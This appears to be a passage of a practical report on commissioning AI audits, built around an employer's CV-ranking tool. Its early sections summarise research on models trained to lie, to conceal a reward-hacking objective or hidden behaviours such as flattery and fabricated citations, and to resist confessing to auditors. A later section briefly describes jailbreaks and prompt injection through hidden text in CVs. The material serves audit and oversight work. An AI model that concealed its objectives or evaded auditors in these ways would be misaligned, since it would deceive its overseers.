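All these scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same auditors on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, or contradicting its own established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the Llama and Mistral models, the auditors did no better than chance at detecting lies in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral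 conditions. Extra training transcripts made auditors that could see hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these auditors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

An employer's CV ranker may give reasons for its rejections that have little to do with its scores, even though nobody has told it to deceive anyone. A lie detector trained on models that were told to lie has not been shown to catch this. An assessor who sells lie detection should have test results for the kind of concealment the buyer is worried about.

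### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Developers offered outside testers little else at the time. Casper and colleagues also report that Google told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

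The first objection to query access is that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test. The assessor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). Query access also hides the separate parts of a product. An assessor who sees only a final score cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it caused a rejection, which makes the fault harder to repair.

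They also warned that black-box results can mislead. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer that knows the tests can correct the outputs for only those cases. Asking a language model to explain its answer does not reliably solve the problem, because its explanations tend not to reflect how it reached the answer.

They say white-box access lets an assessor look for causes. Suppose an assessor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries alone can only produce examples, but with access to the model's internal activity, the assessor can test whether that activity reveals if the user is conservative or liberal. If it does not, that is stronger evidence than query results alone could give that the chatbot will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

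The 2026 experiments support part of this argument. Detection from predictions alone was no better than chance in almost exactly the situation the argument warns about, where developers correct their outputs for a test. The results on lies offer weaker support, because internal access helped greatly with familiar lies but did not reliably help with new ones.

The experiments qualify the argument as it applies to fairness gaps. An assessor with black-box access and enough data can measure the size of a gap well. The experiments did not examine why gaps occur, so the 2024 objections still apply to that question.

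### Looking for a hidden objective

An experiment published in 2025 by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and others tested how access affects what human auditors find. The researchers trained a language model to pursue and conceal a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high marks from its training process instead of doing what the marks are meant to encourage. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, while the team that could only query the model failed.

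The result favours deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and another team might have succeeded under the same conditions. The teams with deeper access received both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. The difference matters to buyers because a vendor might agree to show an assessor some data but never agree to hand over weights.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*, with an AI system as the investigator. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if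 any guess was right.

With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Its best result, 58.0 per cent, came with a black-box tool in which another AI system wrote many varied fragments of text for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some models but never matched the best black-box tools. One tool meant to make the models more honest lowered success to 22.3 per cent, because the models reported faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

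This is the strongest evidence against assuming that deeper access always produces a better audit, but it is weaker evidence that a buyer can manage with a customer account. The best tool needs to send the model raw text outside the usual chat format, which a finished CV product is unlikely to allow. The investigator also used some of its tools poorly. In one case, internal readings clearly pointed to programming tests, the subject of the hidden behaviour, but it kept asking generic coding questions. A skilled human might have learned more from the same access. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

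### Information and time

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to documents, logs or staff interviews, which a buyer might also request, although they say researchers could extend the method to documents and logs. Their classifiers took only five numbers as input, whereas a CV ranker processes pages of text. Their artificial auditors also learned from many examples with known answers, but a real assessor has a single product, without known answers to learn from.

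In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define levels of access by combining three separate elements: access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, with visible reasoning and the option to switch off safety filters; versions without safety training | The system prompt and the model's tools; topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
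| AL2 | Also word probabilities, further training on the evaluator's data, and the filters' responses | Also run-time settings and detailed methods of the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also full internal activity and direct access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for testing dangerous capabilities in frontier models, with the EU's code of practice in mind. "AL2" is a poor fit for an employer auditing a CV ranker, since much of that level concerns safety filters and hazardous knowledge. The separation into three parts helps such a buyer more. A contract that grants generous access for three days may be less useful than one that grants modest access for a month. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with little time cannot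 use extra information, and that in 2025 outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lowest level of access already includes the system prompt, so an assessor who asks a vendor for its scoring instructions is making a modest request by the standards of the field.

Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". This conflicts less than it seems to with the exchange rates that Goyal and colleagues measured, because Charnock and colleagues accept that one aspect can partly offset another. For example, word probabilities can compensate for a short deadline because the evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result. Their example of a case where no substitute works is finding a backdoor, which is very hard to do from outside even with the complete training data.

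In the experiments, extra transcripts could replace some internal access when assessors looked for lies, because the wording of a reply gives some clue that it is false, but extra queries could not replace it when they looked for altered answers, because a bare prediction gives no clue. Before accepting more queries in place of deeper access, a buyer should therefore ask the assessor whether the outputs contain any trace of the suspected problem. The access levels are based on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has yet tested whether an AL2 evaluation finds more than an AL1 evaluation of the same model.

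### Access to people

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says auditors "need access to people, primarily," and argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

This is one practitioner's strongly worded judgement, but an older case supports it. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit of its models by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Anthropic concluded that METR could have found more concerning behaviour if the company had known more about the audit's design, because its own staff knew how to get the most out of the models. An engineer can also tell an assessor in five minutes which of 400 files describes the version now in use.

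Help from the vendor's staff can compromise the assessor's independence, since an engineer who explains the product can also steer the assessor away from a weak spot. It is sensible to let the assessor choose whom to interview and check anything important against the product itself.

### A request for the CV ranker

If the employer's trial had shown a gap that no workable cut-off could fix, the assessor would have to look for the cause in the ranking. The assessor should then ask for the scoring instructions, an interview with their author, and a way to rerun the CVs with the instructions changed. The assessor would not need to request the model's weights, because the most likely causes are in parts of the product that the vendor controls.

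The vendor might refuse to show the instructions and offer unlimited test queries instead. The assessor could then take 500 CVs, add a one-year career break to a copy of each, and compare the scores. If the copies score 6 points lower on average, the assessor has found a likely cause without reading the instructions. Test queries are a reasonable substitute for this question, but each suspicion needs its own test, and the assessor will find only the causes that someone thought to test.

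## Choosing an auditing or red-teaming firm

An employer needs a firm that can use the access it plans to ask for. Anyone can sell AI audits without a licence, and the firms that do have very different skills. Illinois now requires audits of large AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist".

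### Who sells assessments

Algorithm-audit specialists come closest to what most buyers imagine an auditor to be. Examples include ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil in 2016, and BABL AI, founded in 2018. Both firms compare a system's results across groups, read its documentation and interview the people who built it.

Employment statisticians at firms such as DCI Consulting and Resolution Economics analyse hiring and pay records for discrimination cases, a business older than AI auditing, and can defend their figures under cross-examination. They often work for law firms. A law firm such as Duane Morris or CDF Labor Law can also give an opinion on whether the client is complying with the law, which a statistician cannot.

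Accounting and certification firms check whether an organisation's records and practices meet a written standard. BSI, the UK's national standards body, and the American firms Schellman and A-LIGN do this for AI. BSI (2025) said in July that the Big Four accountancy firms were understood to be starting AI audit programmes.

Red-teaming companies mostly grew out of computer security. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attacks against a model or an AI agent (a system that can act by itself). The attacks include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as invisible white text in a CV. The software then ranks the weaknesses by severity. A library of known attacks is a cheap way to catch common faults, but a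 buyer worried about an unusual combination of weaknesses needs people to look for it.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR (founded in 2022) and Transluce (founded in 2024) mainly study the most capable general-purpose models. An employer is much more likely to read their reports on the model used in a product it buys than to hire them.

The employer with the CV ranker already knows that women pass less often than men. A statistician could confirm the gap and estimate how likely it is to be due to chance, but the employer needs someone to find its cause in the vendor's scoring instructions. An algorithm-audit specialist suits that job better, perhaps under a lawyer's direction if the employer wants to keep the result privileged. A certification firm would mostly examine how the vendor manages its work, and a red team would look for ways to cheat the ranker.

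### How many firms there are, and what they charge

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, employing some 12,600 people and contributing £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of them specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that also sell other services, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do the work in-house. A buyer looking for an outside assessor would therefore find most candidates among the specialists and diversified firms, which make up about half the total.

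The number of specialists had grown from 17 in a 2023 government study, though some of that increase may come from differences in how the two studies counted. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites the 2024 research for both the figure of 524 and a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so the size of the market depends heavily on who is counted. None of these figures include non-profits or universities.

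The AI security market has grown too. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports that desk research found 66 providers in the UK in 2025 and 111 in 2026. Providers mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service, and for AI, this commonly included red-teaming. Large providers offered a wide range of services, while small ones typically offered one or two.

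The same survey is one of the few official sources on prices. In it, 48 AI security providers estimated how much one customer pays per year for each of their most popular services, covering 236 services in total.

| Estimated annual cost for one customer | AI security services | Other software security services |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 or more | 37% | 7% |
| Nothing | 35% | Not given separately |
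| Under £5,000 | Not given separately | 39% |

These figures cover training and monitoring as well as testing, so they are a poor guide to the price of a particular red-team exercise. Providers said they price most AI work case by case, and a few were still at the proof-of-concept stage. If a service is free, buyers have reason to ask why, since it may be a way to sell something else. The survey did not cover bias audits.

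Buyers also find it hard to judge what they are offered. In a separate survey of 1,347 British business leaders, DSIT found that 62 per cent were familiar with bias audits and 35 per cent with red-teaming. The department also cites research which found that larger assurance providers tended to offer a full audit with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to offer a more hands-off audit of governance. An employer could buy a governance audit, which examines policies and responsibilities, and learn only from the final report that the auditor had not tested the product on any CVs.

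### When a security vendor or a developer buys the tester

A buyer should also check who owns the firm, because the owner may have changed recently. SecurityWeek counted eight security deals involving AI companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025. That year, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point, another security vendor, bought Lakera. Both acquired companies sold tools for attacking AI systems as well as defending them.

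The pattern continued in 2026. In August, the security company Fortinet bought Virtue AI, which automates the testing of AI systems (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026). That month Anaconda, which supplies software to AI developers, bought Enkrypt AI, a security and compliance company (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November, CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler, whose software records and explains what AI agents do. Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report that the prices were $95 million and $400 million.

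In March 2026 the model developer OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find weaknesses in their AI systems, and would build the technology into Frontier, its own platform for AI agents. Promptfoo was founded only in 2024, but TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* repeats OpenAI's statement that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust its products.

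Security vendors and model developers that own testing firms have different conflicts of interest. CrowdStrike sells software that protects AI agents while they run, so it gains when a test finds weaknesses that such software can guard against. Its testers have little reason to hide faults, but they may exaggerate some or recommend their own company's remedy. OpenAI has the opposite incentive when Promptfoo tests a product built on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI could lose business if the results are bad. It could also gain business from bad results when the product uses a competitor's model. None of the reports on these deals alleges that an owner has altered a result, and a buyer need not assume that one will. But the firm is no longer an outsider when it tests products in which its owner has an interest, and a report that calls it independent should disclose the ownership.

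Promptfoo also publishes an open-source testing tool, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI to acquire AI security platform Promptfoo* reports that OpenAI and Promptfoo will continue to develop it. Anyone can read the tool's code, choose the tests and run them without the owner's involvement. An employer that does this depends much less on OpenAI's good faith than one that pays OpenAI's staff to decide what to test and how serious the results are.

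An assessor's ownership can also reduce its access. A vendor that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may refuse to show its scoring instructions to a tester that OpenAI owns, even if the tester promises to keep them secret. An employer can protect itself with a contract term that requires the assessor to give notice of any sale of the firm and lets the employer cancel and recover its data.

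### Four roles under one title

Even an assessor with no awkward owner may be selling something other than an audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners in New York City's bias-audit system between July 2023 and January 2024. They found little agreement on what an auditor does. The people they interviewed fell into four broad roles, and some filled more than one:

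- **Preparing the client.** The firm helps a company collect the right data and organise its records before an audit.
- **Auditing.** The firm calculates the results and writes the report.
- **Advising on fixes.** The firm recommends ways to reduce the problems it or someone else has found.
- **Certifying the audit.** The firm confirms that an audit followed a proper method.

For the CV ranker, preparation might mean matching each applicant's score to the sex given on the form. An auditor would then calculate the impact ratio, an adviser might suggest removing the deduction for career breaks, and a certifier would check the auditor's work. An employer that asks for "an AI audit" could get a quote for any of these, so the contract should describe the result the employer wants.

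The interviews cover only part of the trade. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. The large management consultancies were not doing this work in New York at the time. The interviews are still valuable evidence because they record how auditors describe their own job, including the parts that reflect badly on it. For example, auditors said that vendors often resisted giving them data.

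### Whether one firm may both advise and audit

The interviewees disagreed most about whether auditors should advise clients. Two said an independent auditor must not tell a client how to fix a problem, and should only give a review, score or grade at one point in time. They declined to call themselves auditors because they also helped clients prepare. Others saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made a better audit possible.

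New York's law requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the product or the employer, but does not say which other services the auditor may sell. Groves and colleagues found that many auditors they interviewed had audited companies they already had relationships with. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit because they considered it independent enough.

Financial incentives make the conflict harder to avoid. Two interviewees said that broader advisory work paid better than an audit, which a client might buy once a year or only once. A firm may therefore treat the audit as a way to win the larger contract. It could be too lenient in order to keep the client happy, or too harsh in order to create more problems for its advisers to solve.

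People on both sides borrow arguments from financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Two of the New York interviewees cited the Act as a standard that AI auditing did not meet.

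The accountancy profession has argued against going further. Accounting Today's *A shared commitment to informative, accurate and independent audits* cites a paper in which the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, found no conclusive evidence for a complete ban on non-audit services and warned that rules meant to make auditors more independent can reduce their expertise. The industry has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about expertise is fair, since an assessor who has helped build hiring tools will probably find faults that someone without that experience would miss.

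Koivula and Tlaie say research on financial audits shows that financial dependence biases findings in management's favour. This does not directly contradict the industry's paper. A firm that sells only audits still depends on the client for its fee, so a ban on consulting would leave part of the problem in place. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), objects to auditors being paid by the clients they audit. It quotes the accounting scholar J. Edward Ketz, who called this arrangement "a patronage system".

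A buyer can get most of the benefit of an assessor's advice without the conflict of interest by having someone else test any fix the assessor makes. Suppose the assessor finds that the ranker deducts 6 points for a career break. The assessor should be free to say that removing the deduction might help. But if the same firm then rewrites the vendor's scoring instructions, another firm should do the second test, or the employer can repeat its original trial.

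### What credentials prove

Most certificates that a vendor or an assessor displays concern how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from late 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control its AI work. A vendor of CV-screening software could meet it by making someone responsible for bias, assessing the risk on a schedule and recording what it did about it. Its software might still pass 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, because the certificate doesn't cover the product's behaviour.

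ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI published in July 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify those management systems, including the competence of their auditors. A 42001 certificate from a body that meets 42006 is therefore better evidence that the vendor has the system it describes, but it is not evidence of how the product scores a CV. BSI presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The warning is plausible, but BSI also sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001.

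| Credential | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a working system for managing AI risks | Whether this product is fair, accurate or secure |
| Certifier's compliance with ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier is competent to audit management systems | Whether it can test a product |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant examined the company's controls over matters such as data security | Whether the AI's decisions are sound |
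| An individual's degree or professional licence | The person has training in statistics, law, accounting or another field | Whether the person has tested systems of this kind |

A buyer should read the scope of any certificate before relying on it. A large vendor may have certified only one office or product line, and the CV ranker may belong to a different one.

Some newer schemes include testing. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recently announced a combined SOC 2 examination and certification under AIUC-1, the underwriting company's standard for AI agents. It includes technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. The results are closer to what a buyer wants to know than a management certificate is, but a standard test of an agent will not measure whether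 one employer's cut-off excludes women.

Credentials for assessors are less developed. In September 2025 DSIT reported that existing certificates of competence in AI assurance were of uncertain quality. No organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, had issued any of them. The department considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular audit methods, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because methods and standards were still changing too fast for the other two.

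Progress on professional standards has been slow. *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, notes that the field has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. A year after DSIT published its plan, techUK's *One year on* reported that a consortium was still working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. For now, an example of a firm's past work is better evidence than a certificate. Auditors in the New York interviews had backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Any of these could be useful for auditing a CV ranker, but none is enough for the whole job.

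### Auditors ask for rules on auditors

In November 2026, two people at American assessment firms called for rules on their own industry. They were responding to the White House Accord, under which six AI companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, objected that the accord does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance (as disclosed in the article), so rules that favour accredited firms would probably bring it business.

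Three days later, Federal News Network published *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan, vice president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN. He argued that the accord "needs rules for people like me". A-LIGN sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, SOC 2 reports and red-teaming, and Sullivan is open about the commercial interest. He says one benefit of a credible market is that careful auditors would not be "undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

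The proposals deserve support even though they come from firms that sell audits. The New York interviewees described much the same gaps two years earlier, and Groves and colleagues, who sell no audits, also recommended clear requirements for independence and standards for auditors. The firms' financial interest matters more in the details of the rules. Requiring assessors to disclose their clients would cost a small specialist almost nothing, but expensive accreditation could drive small specialists out of the market and leave buyers with fewer firms and higher prices. Desai partly accepts this point and asks for standards that smaller developers can afford.

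An employer can require these disclosures in its own contract without waiting for a rule. If a firm refuses to name its other clients in the industry, that refusal is useful information to the employer.

### Payment models

How an assessor is paid affects its independence and its access to the product. Usually the vendor or the buyer chooses the firm and pays it, but other arrangements are meant to keep the payer from controlling the assessor.

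| Who pays | Who selects the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor | The assessor risks losing the client if it reports serious faults |
| Buyer | Buyer | The vendor may refuse access; the buyer may want a convenient answer |
| Vendor | Buyer, trade association or public body | The vendor can still narrow the scope or delay access |
| Several companies, through a common fund | The fund | Large contributors may influence the fund's rules |
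| Donors with no stake in the product | The donors or the assessor | Income is unpredictable and covers few assessments |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers of general-purpose models pay into a common fund. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on such models, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. They compare these sums to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay them. Assessors who worked with a single developer would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

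The plan addresses conflicts of interest that would remain if the only change were who pays the assessor. An assessor may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie list both among the threats to independence, and a buyer can ask about both. The plan's weakness is that developers would have to pay for scrutiny they cannot control. The first version would also rely on the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, for its initial funding.

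Buyers of ordinary products could use the idea on a smaller scale. If 200 employers using the same CV ranker each paid $500 into a fund run by their trade association, they would have $100,000 for an assessment that none of them could justify alone. The association would choose the firm and negotiate with the vendor. Each employer would still have to check how the ranker works with its own cut-off and applicants.

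A single employer with some bargaining power can get a similar result by contract. The contract can require the vendor to pay for an annual assessment but let the employer pick the firm from a list of three that the vendor has approved for confidentiality. The vendor still influences the list, so the employer should be able to add names to it. The vendor should also have to pay the fee whatever the report concludes.

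AVERI, the research institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote the auditing of frontier AI, refuses cash from frontier companies. This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure, because the institute has no fees from those companies to lose. But an organisation with this rule still needs the companies' cooperation to see anything that isn't public, and it must find other funders. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient for the whole field. A commercial firm that audits hiring tools could hardly refuse money from everyone with an interest in the result, so an employer can realistically aim only to find out about a firm's conflicts of interest and avoid the worst ones.

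### The assessor's own security

An assessor may hold the names, sex and ethnicity of thousands of applicants, the vendor's confidential scoring instructions, and a list of ways to break the product. Having all of this in one place makes the assessor a more convenient target for thieves than the employer or the vendor. The employer will probably have to answer to its applicants if the assessor loses their data, and a firm that is careless with data also gives the vendor a good reason to refuse access.

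The assessor can reduce the danger by taking less data. To calculate an impact ratio, it needs each applicant's score, outcome and group, but not their name or address. If it has to rerun whole CVs, it can do so inside the vendor's or the employer's own systems without keeping a copy. The contract should name the people who will have access and set a date for deleting the data. It should also say whether the firm may send CVs to another company's AI model, since many assessors now use such models.

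Testing can also do damage directly, especially if the product can send emails or change records. A contractor's misconfiguration reportedly caused a 2026 test incident at Meta. Wherever possible, a red team should work on a separate copy of the product with invented applicants, and someone at the employer should be able to stop the test at any hour. A SOC 2 report on the assessor is useful here because it covers data security.

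### Questions for a candidate firm

- Who will do the work, and which similar products have those people tested?
- What could the firm fail to find with the access the employer expects to get?
- Will it test the product itself, or only examine policies and records?
- Who owns the firm, and has it or its staff had money, shares or work from the vendor or the model's developer in the past three years?
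- Will it also sell advice on fixing what it finds, and who would retest the product afterwards?
- Can the vendor change or block any part of the report?
- Where will the firm keep the applicants' data, and when will it delete them?
- Can it show an earlier report, with the client's name removed, that reached an unwelcome conclusion?

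## Obtaining the vendor's documentation

Assessors usually start with documents, because reading costs less than testing and shows which tests are worth running. The employer can request most of the documents itself before signing a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### What to ask for

The table lists the documents in the order an assessor would use them. A model card is a developer's short account of what a model is for, how the developer built it and how it performed in tests. A system card covers the model and the software around it.

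| Document | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and limits | Which uses the vendor supports | How well the product performs in them |
| Model and version in use | Which test results and reports apply | How that version behaves |
| System or model card | Known weaknesses and headline test results | How the product behaves with the vendor's instructions and the employer's settings |
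| Validation study | Whether scores predicted something useful for the people tested | Whether they do so for this employer's applicants |
| Description of the test data | Who was in the test and where their records came from | Results for people the test left out |
| Earlier audit reports, with their scope | What an assessor found in one version at one time | Anything outside the scope |
| Change log | Whether the product has changed since those tests | Whether a change affected the scores |
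| Incident history | Faults the vendor noticed, and its response | Faults that nobody noticed or reported |
| List of subcontractors | Which other companies handle the data or hold missing documents | What those companies will disclose |

The first two documents can save a lot of reading. If the vendor built its CV ranker for office jobs and the employer hires warehouse staff, even a good validation study is of little use. The version matters because each later document describes the product as it was on a particular date, and the employer needs the change log to check whether the product has changed since.

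When reading a validation study, assessors also need to check what the vendor compared the scores with. Suppose the ranker's scores agree with recruiters' past choices 85 per cent of the time. If those recruiters tended to reject people who had taken parental leave, a ranker that copied their habit would do well in the study. Later job performance is a better comparison, but the vendor will have that data only for people who were hired.

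An empty incident history could mean that nothing went wrong, or that the vendor has no way for customers to report faults. The employer should ask how the vendor collects reports and how many it received last year.

### What vendors told local governments

American local governments have asked vendors for this kind of information on a large scale. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public-sector members, wrote an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors and keeps a searchable public registry of the answers. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

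Two of the researchers scored each answer from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and 10 scored 2. One vendor wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another wrote that the model was "trained by customer staff".

Test results were just as scarce. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Some vendors gave a figure without saying what they had tested, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't interpret that figure without knowing which questions the vendor asked and what counted as a correct response. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an outsider could not repeat them. Asked about performance,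 one vendor reported that staff spent 70 to 90 per cent less time writing reports, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports were right.

The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors often saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise, since it might be the first thing a potential customer read about them. Some officials wanted much the same from it. One told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and asked only how the product would solve the problem. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, so a vague answer can pass.

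The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and nobody checked whether the disclosures were true. The scores may also understate what a determined buyer can get, because the form is voluntary and vendors expect competitors to read it. An official described getting a better answer from a vendor that "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend following up with the vendor when an answer lacks detail. For example, if a vendor says that people review every output for bias, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are, what they look for and how often they change the result.

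Government agencies have long bought algorithms without this information. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 American agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about the algorithms they were using, such as the training data and the inputs behind each decision.

### Documents that nobody wrote

A vendor may fail to send a document because the document does not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews research on why AI companies keep poor records. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional. Healthcare has clear requirements for creating and updating records, but the rules for AI are vaguer and regulators rarely enforce them.

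Some of these documents cannot be recreated later. A vendor can write a statement of purpose in an afternoon and run a new validation study in a few weeks. But if nobody recorded which CVs went into the training data, any account written now would be partly guesswork, and the engineers who chose them may have left. The employer should therefore ask when the vendor wrote each document. A description of the test data dated shortly after the employer requested it deserves more questions than one dated before the test.

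It also helps to ask the vendor whether a document is confidential or doesn't exist. If no study exists, the employer should arrange a test instead of negotiating for access.

### Documents held further up the chain

Other documents belong to a company with which the employer has no contract, such as the developer of the CV ranker's language model. The vendor is one of the developer's many customers and usually has little power to demand these documents. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form. A vendor that cannot find out why its service stopped is unlikely to obtain a developer's training records.

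Davis and colleagues reviewed research on audits that look beyond the model to how an AI system's parts, users and surroundings work together. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Only about a quarter discuss explicit involvement by vendors, who help with the audit trail but do not lead the audit. Nearly three quarters use internal auditing. Davis and colleagues suggest that insiders play a large part because they already have the access an audit needs.

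The review covers how researchers design audits, so it cannot show how often vendors refuse to help. About two thirds of the 58 documents propose or conceptualise an audit method without applying an existing one. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses the two years in which outside assessment grew fastest. One of its cases shows that even a large company can lack access. When auditors examined AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what both the auditors and AstraZeneca itself could examine.

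Developers also publish less than they could. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company has disclosed a particular fact. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies and found that they fell into three groups.

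| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 may reflect stricter marking, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

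Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without knowing the overlap, a buyer cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to a test answer or had seen it in training.

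The four companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than the rest, particularly about the data, labour and computing power used to build their models. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, but an employer choosing between two similar products can reasonably ask which developer's model each one uses and check that developer's score.

### One request, followed to its end

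Suppose the employer's trial of the CV ranker shows that women score lower than men, and the employer suspects that the ranker penalises career breaks. The employer could then ask the vendor for test results on CVs with career breaks.

The sales representative sends a brochure in which the vendor claims to test its products for bias. The employer asks for the study. A week later the product team sends a four-page study, done in January, of 3,000 CVs from software engineers. It compares men with women and does not mention career breaks. The change log shows that the vendor switched to a newer language model in May, so the study describes a product that the employer would not be buying.

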